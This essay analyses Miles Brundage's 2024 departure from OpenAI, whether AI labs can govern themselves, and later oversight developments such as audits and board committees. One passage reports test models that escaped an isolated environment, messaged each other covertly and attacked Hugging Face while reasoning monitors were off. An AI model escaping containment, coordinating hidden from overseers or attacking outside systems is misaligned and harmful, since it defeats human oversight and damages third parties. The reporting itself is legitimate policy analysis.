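This distorts the comparison more for some people than for others. We can infer almost nothing about Saunders's views from his "no comment", since he criticised OpenAI freely once the agreements were public. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, so he was free to criticise OpenAI, although he still had to keep its secrets. Sutskever and Leike both posted within days of leaving, when they might not have signed anything yet. Both were under the same pressure, but Leike criticised the company anyway. A promise not to criticise wouldn't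 have required Sutskever to predict success, so it can't fully explain his post.

Some people drew the opposite lesson from the silence. An X user called Mason argued that anyone who really thought their employer was about to destroy humanity would break a contract to say so. That would follow if the person were certain, but someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% might reasonably decide that a lawsuit would do more harm than good, and still be right to worry.

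Brundage left five months after all this came out, so the agreement is a poor explanation for his mildness. If he held equity, which is likely after six years, he still needed OpenAI's cooperation to sell it. That would have given him another reason for tact, besides the offer of funding and his hopes for future recruits.

### Was Brundage the moderate one?

| | Whom it is about | Present or direction | What it blames | Advice about staying | What he did next |
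|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders | OpenAI, then the whole industry | Direction: doubts they will be ready in time | Incentives to move fast, and OpenAI's own choices | None | Campaigned for outside testing and protection for whistleblowers |
| Kokotajlo | Mainly OpenAI | Both: not ready, and he doesn't trust it to act responsibly | OpenAI's leaders and commercial incentives | None, but wished he had left sooner | Exposed the agreements and campaigned for regulation |
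| Sutskever | OpenAI | Direction: confident of success | Nothing | None | Founded Safe Superintelligence |
| Leike | OpenAI | Both: overdue, and probably off course | The leaders' priorities | Urged the people still there to change the culture | Joined Anthropic |
| Brundage | OpenAI, every other frontier lab and the world | Present only | Incentives in general, and weak regulation | Yes, for most people | Founded AVERI |

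Brundage accused nobody at OpenAI, which made his statement more moderate than all the others except Sutskever's. Leike blamed the leaders' priorities, and Kokotajlo and Saunders left because they no longer trusted the company. Distrust is harder to repair than a disagreement over priorities. OpenAI could have answered much of Leike's thread by giving his team more computing power, but it's difficult to see what it could have offered Kokotajlo to regain his trust.

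Brundage's claim was the broadest of the five. Saunders came closest, because he included the whole industry when he told senators that no one knows how to make AGI safe, but only Brundage added that the world wasn't ready either. His claim makes OpenAI look less negligent, since it implies that competitors are no better prepared, but it is worse news for everyone else. Leike could respond to his own complaint by moving to Anthropic, where he continued his alignment research. If Brundage was right, Anthropic wasn't ready either, and changing employers wouldn't solve the problem.

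Leike wasn't pessimistic about the science. *Jan Leike*, a profile for Time (Booth, 2024), quoted him as optimistic that "we can figure this problem out". So his fear about the trajectory was about OpenAI, and he could hold it while expecting somebody else to succeed.

Brundage and Leike differed less in their advice to colleagues than one might expect. Brundage told most people they should work at OpenAI. Leike didn't recommend the company, but he didn't tell anyone to leave it either. He told the staff he believed they could "ship" the cultural change it needed and that he was counting on them. Both men thought OpenAI's employees would decide a great deal.

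### Brundage's later criticism

Brundage became more critical of OpenAI after he left. In a March 2025 post about its approach to safety, the company looked back on GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose full version it had at first withheld for fear of misuse. OpenAI attributed this caution to an outdated belief that AGI would arrive in one sudden leap, so the only way to practise for it was to treat weak systems as if they were dangerous.

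Brundage had worked on that release. Nolan (2025) reported his reply on X in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. Brundage praised most of the post but said that none of the caution over GPT-2 had rested on a belief in sudden leaps. OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one, as it claimed to do in 2025. He objected most to the burden of proof he thought the company was setting, which treated concerns as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

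Brundage had some personal stake in this, since he was defending his own work. But his objection is serious, partly because he agreed with OpenAI's premise. His farewell post had also described progress towards AGI as a matter of degree. OpenAI took gradual progress as a reason to relax about each new model, but he didn't think that followed. Systems that improve gradually can still become dangerous, and a company that waits for overwhelming evidence may get it too late.

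This was much sharper than anything in the farewell post, and he directed it at OpenAI by name. He was responding to something the company had only just published, so it doesn't show that he had been hiding his opinion in October. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment, and Brundage declined to comment further.

By January 2026 he was again talking about the industry as a whole, and at AVERI's launch he called for outside audits of the top labs (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies who, Brundage said, "know where the bodies are buried". He didn't name the companies.

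## What the statement implied about AI companies governing themselves

Brundage's post contains most of an argument that AI companies are unable to govern themselves. He spread it across his answers to several questions and didn't state the conclusion, so readers had to put the pieces together.

### The argument, step by step

| Step | Did Brundage write it? |
|---|---|
| No frontier lab is ready for AGI | Yes |
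| Regulation settles few of a lab's decisions | Yes, to explain why a lab's culture matters |
| A company's interests can differ from society's | Yes |
| Labs can't verify one another's safety, so each expects the others to cut corners | Yes |
| Regulation can reduce these problems | Yes |
| Companies can't govern themselves safely | No |

The first step, that companies are unready, made the headlines, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. A company can recognize that it is unready and fix the problem without a regulator. The steps about incentives matter more because they give reasons to expect that it won't, and they would support outside rules even if every lab were ready today.

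Brundage attributed the gap between private and public interests partly to "unpriced negative externalities", or harms to people who had no part in a decision. For example, a lab that skips a month of testing keeps the revenue from the earlier release, while strangers bear most of the harm if the model helps someone attack a power grid. He acknowledged that commercial incentives sometimes encourage safety, but thought it irresponsible to assume they were sufficient, especially for risks that are new, diffuse, or unlikely but enormous.

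Made-up numbers can illustrate the step about verification. Suppose two labs can each spend three months on safety tests or rush to release a model immediately. If both test, each gains 2 compared with both rushing. A lab that tests alone loses 4, because its rival takes its customers, and a lab that rushes alone gains 1. Both labs would most prefer to test together. But if a lab thinks the chance that its rival will test is p, testing is worth 2p − 4(1 − p) and rushing is worth p. The lab can't see what its rival is doing, and it should test only if p is above 80%.

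If two labs rush only because each doubts that the other is testing, an inspector they both trust could solve the problem without a new law by telling each lab what the other is doing. But if a lab gains more by rushing while its rival tests than by testing too, the inspector's report won't help unless somebody penalises the lab that rushes. Brundage mentioned both kinds of difficulty, since labs may doubt what their rivals are doing now or expect them to change their minds later. He didn't estimate how much a lab gains by rushing, which determines whether outside checks would be enough or the labs would also need binding rules.

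Brundage wrote only that regulation "can help reduce" the gap between private and public interests, and he expected corporate policies to be critical as well as government ones. Readers who took the post as a rejection of self-governance drew a conclusion that he had not stated.

### The June 2024 letter

Four months before Brundage's post, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, and six signed anonymously. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that they did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were enough to change this.

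Brundage thought companies wouldn't necessarily give safety the attention it deserves by default. The signatories went further and thought companies had reason to avoid oversight. They also dismissed the kind of board reform that he counted as progress. They wanted protection for people who spoke up outside the company, whereas he had urged his colleagues to speak up inside OpenAI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them didn't yet involve breaking the law.

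The signatories' demands were mild given how weak they thought company governance was. They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements over risk-related criticism, set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, support open criticism, and not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels fail. All four are voluntary promises. If governance is as weak as the signatories thought, it's unclear why a company would keep them when doing so went against its interests. The better defence of the demands is that broken promises are easier to notice when employees can speak freely.

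In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026), Brockman defended unusual company structures, saying that no existing corporate structure fully fits OpenAI's mission, so the company had to innovate. That is a good reason to design a new structure, but it doesn't address the signatories' doubt that any such structure could withstand financial pressure.

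### Objections to the argument

OpenAI hadn't built AGI in October 2024, so it could reasonably have replied that it didn't have to be ready yet, since a lab can postpone a release until its safeguards work. That defence is weaker for governments, which can't set up a competent regulator in the few weeks before a launch. Brundage used to tell people that forecasting AI progress wasn't the best use of their time, because many useful policies don't depend on the exact date. He changed his mind when he concluded that most policymakers won't act until they see the situation as urgent, citing the ignored warnings before COVID.

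OpenAI's defenders could also point to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Altman was a member when OpenAI (2024) announced it, but he left that September and Kolter became chair. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the company's leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until its concerns were addressed. Kolter and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who also sat on the committee, had joined the board that summer, so they were probably among the additions Brundage welcomed.

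Tech.co's *Sam Altman Leaves OpenAI's Safety Committee but Accountability Still Questioned* (2024) pointed out that this "independent" committee consisted of people already on OpenAI's board. The more basic problem is that the committee governs only one company. Its members could delay an OpenAI model for three months, but they would have no say over what Google released in the meantime. So although a good board can do a lot to improve OpenAI's culture, it can do very little about the company's fear of being overtaken.

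The best defence of dispersing a team like Brundage's appeared two years later in an article about a different team. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) argued that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. Safety staff who sit with the engineers may have more influence. But then no single team sees every risk, and outsiders don't know whom to hold responsible. Advice about whether the whole company is ready seems especially hard to divide among teams.

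Brundage partly agreed with people who feared bad regulation, since he thought many of the ideas in circulation were bad or vague. He was particularly interested in using powers that governments already had and in shaping how they carried out laws they had already passed, such as the EU AI Act, because he saw little time to set up new institutions. He also wanted Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute properly, so that officials could think more clearly about AI before they wrote rules for it. This is a good reply to the worry that regulators don't know enough, though it won't satisfy someone who thinks any rule written now will be obsolete in two years.

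### Later evidence: the teams and the Hugging Face attack

Brundage left open whether OpenAI and the world were on track to be ready for AGI. The events below happened after 2024, so they are evidence on that question rather than reactions to his statement.

Some projects from Brundage's team went to Mission Alignment, which OpenAI disbanded in early 2026. Platformer reported in February that its leader, Josh Achiam, had become the company's "chief futurist". Achiam wrote that he would study how the world will change in response to AI, according to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026). This overlaps with Brundage's interest in the world's readiness, but by August Achiam had also left OpenAI.

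In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web that "we have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quoted Brockman as saying the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

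Both sides agree that senior staff in separate groups now handle the different risks, so they disagree mainly about whether a team still exists. Jain's role partly addresses the complaint that nobody sees the whole picture. CTech called AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment "predecessors" of Preparedness, but Preparedness already existed when Brundage left. It also tested models, while his team mostly gave advice. The three closures are therefore better evidence that OpenAI dislikes separate safety teams than that it kept eliminating the same job.

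Events inside the company that summer are stronger evidence. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, collected the published details. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The company's tools for monitoring models' written reasoning weren't running on these tests. OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

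In 2024, Brundage had asked his colleagues to make rigorous decisions about models used inside the company. This failure happened internally, before any release, and with existing models, so it's hard to call the company ready, even by a modest standard.

OpenAI also failed to meet its own standard. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy for deciding when a model is safe enough, left out safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities because OpenAI intended to update the document before any model reached that level. As Not For Private Gain pointed out, OpenAI then designated its Astra model as having critical cyber capabilities without first updating the framework.

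OpenAI slowed down, citing both the attack and early evidence about Astra in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety. The pause counts in favour of self-governance, because OpenAI accepted a delay while competitors carried on. But OpenAI also decided how long the delay would last, and it restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

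### The "AGI era" and the proposed limits

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI launched Astra, and Brockman told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and didn't formally declare that OpenAI had achieved it. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) thought Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term, and noted that Altman was also inviting people to look back on the launch as the moment AGI arrived.

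Brundage had complained in 2024 that the term "AGI" suggests a single threshold, and Brockman's hedges give that complaint some support. But they don't justify the objection that readiness wasn't needed yet. If the AGI era has begun, the "relevant time" Brundage wrote about has arrived, and even if the term means nothing, his definition of readiness still applies to whatever models the labs have.

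Six days later Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he didn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was "currently on track" to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and called these estimates subjective.

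This is the most direct answer anyone at OpenAI has given to the question Brundage left open. It covers only one part of readiness, and Christiano said that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's own practices. He thought that companies could do a lot by themselves, by slowing down when necessary and sharing evidence about risks, but that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries.

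By then OpenAI's leaders were themselves making Brundage's argument about rivals. Axios ran a story headlined *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). Later in September, at the UN Security Council, Altman called for global standards and said that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

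On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presented the limits as a way to keep people in charge while AI continues to improve. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

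They argued that cautious labs need shared rules to avoid falling behind, and said that OpenAI had paused training and testing again in September "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026) noticed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Without someone checking, each lab would still have to guess what the others were doing. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want its rivals to slow down when it does, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

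Hours earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a "speed limit" on AI development. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Two labs were therefore restraining themselves to some degree, each on terms it had chosen.

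### Laws, the board committee and outside audits

Outside oversight of OpenAI was stronger by late 2026 than when Brundage left. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California let the company restructure, with conditions, as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission. WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* lists Delaware's conditions. Directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security issues. The Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

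Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) said the result was still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but called it "a substantial improvement" on the company's first proposal. The committee's power no longer depends purely on self-governance, because OpenAI now has an obligation to two states to maintain it.

The committee has used that power. Kolter, citing confidentiality, declined to tell reporters whether it had ever halted a release, according to a story carried by Fortune (2025). But he testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and met no pushback. This is evidence against the view that company boards never restrain anything, though the public learned of it only because of the lawsuit. Not For Private Gain also found no public sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time, had its own staff. It couldn't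 determine whether anyone had told the committee about the problems that preceded the Hugging Face attack.

The conditions also required that, within a year, a second director besides Kolter sit only on the nonprofit's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Christiano's appointment would satisfy this if he stays off the company's board.

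New laws have had a more mixed effect. California's SB 53 exposes OpenAI to penalties if it breaks its published safety framework. But OpenAI wrote a separate document to comply with the law, and Not For Private Gain considers it weaker than the company's Preparedness Framework. For example, the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to working with outside testers, while the new document says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input". Companies have a reason to promise less when they can be fined for breaking rules they wrote themselves. In Europe, Kahn reported, the code of practice for the EU AI Act calls for labs to give outside evaluators free access to models that could pose systemic risks. This addresses Brundage's worry about verification more directly.

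Brundage wants independent audits of AI companies, and he founded AVERI to promote them. He told Kahn he had learned at OpenAI that companies "kind of write their own rules" about working with outside experts. The institute's main proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), calls for auditors to check a company's safety claims against confidential material, including how it trains its models and records its decisions. Auditors would examine the whole company, not only its released products. Testing only OpenAI's public models in June 2026, for example, would have revealed nothing about the agents that attacked Hugging Face soon afterwards.

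The proposal has four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best of current practice, in which outsiders test particular systems and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At Level 2, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading labs, auditors see more and rely less on the company's word. At Level 4, they could rule out any serious deception by the company. To keep auditors honest, the proposal includes waiting periods for people who move between labs and audit firms, and a body to audit the auditors, modeled on the American board that has overseen financial auditors since the Enron scandal.

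AVERI doesn't plan to become a large auditor itself, and no general law forces labs to accept audits of this kind. Brundage hopes that insurers, investors and corporate customers will demand them. They might, but they will mostly care about their own losses, and Brundage argued in 2024 that the worst risks fall on everyone else. AVERI's funding also deserves some scrutiny, since one donor is an AI insurance company that could benefit from wider auditing.

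In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage wrote that outside scrutiny of AI had grown from almost nothing to something within a decade, but remained far below what other technologies receive. He based this partly on scores he had asked AI systems to produce, and told readers not to take the details too seriously. He also doubted that government approval before each release would often be the right approach for AI. In April 2026 he discussed the weaknesses of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act on a Lawfare podcast, *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026).

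Brundage and colleagues concede that audits at Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible. That is a problem for the limits that Altman and Brockman want, because a lab that slows down under an agreement needs to know that its rivals aren't secretly breaking it. Labs could begin with the weaker audits available now, but they would still have to rely heavily on trust.
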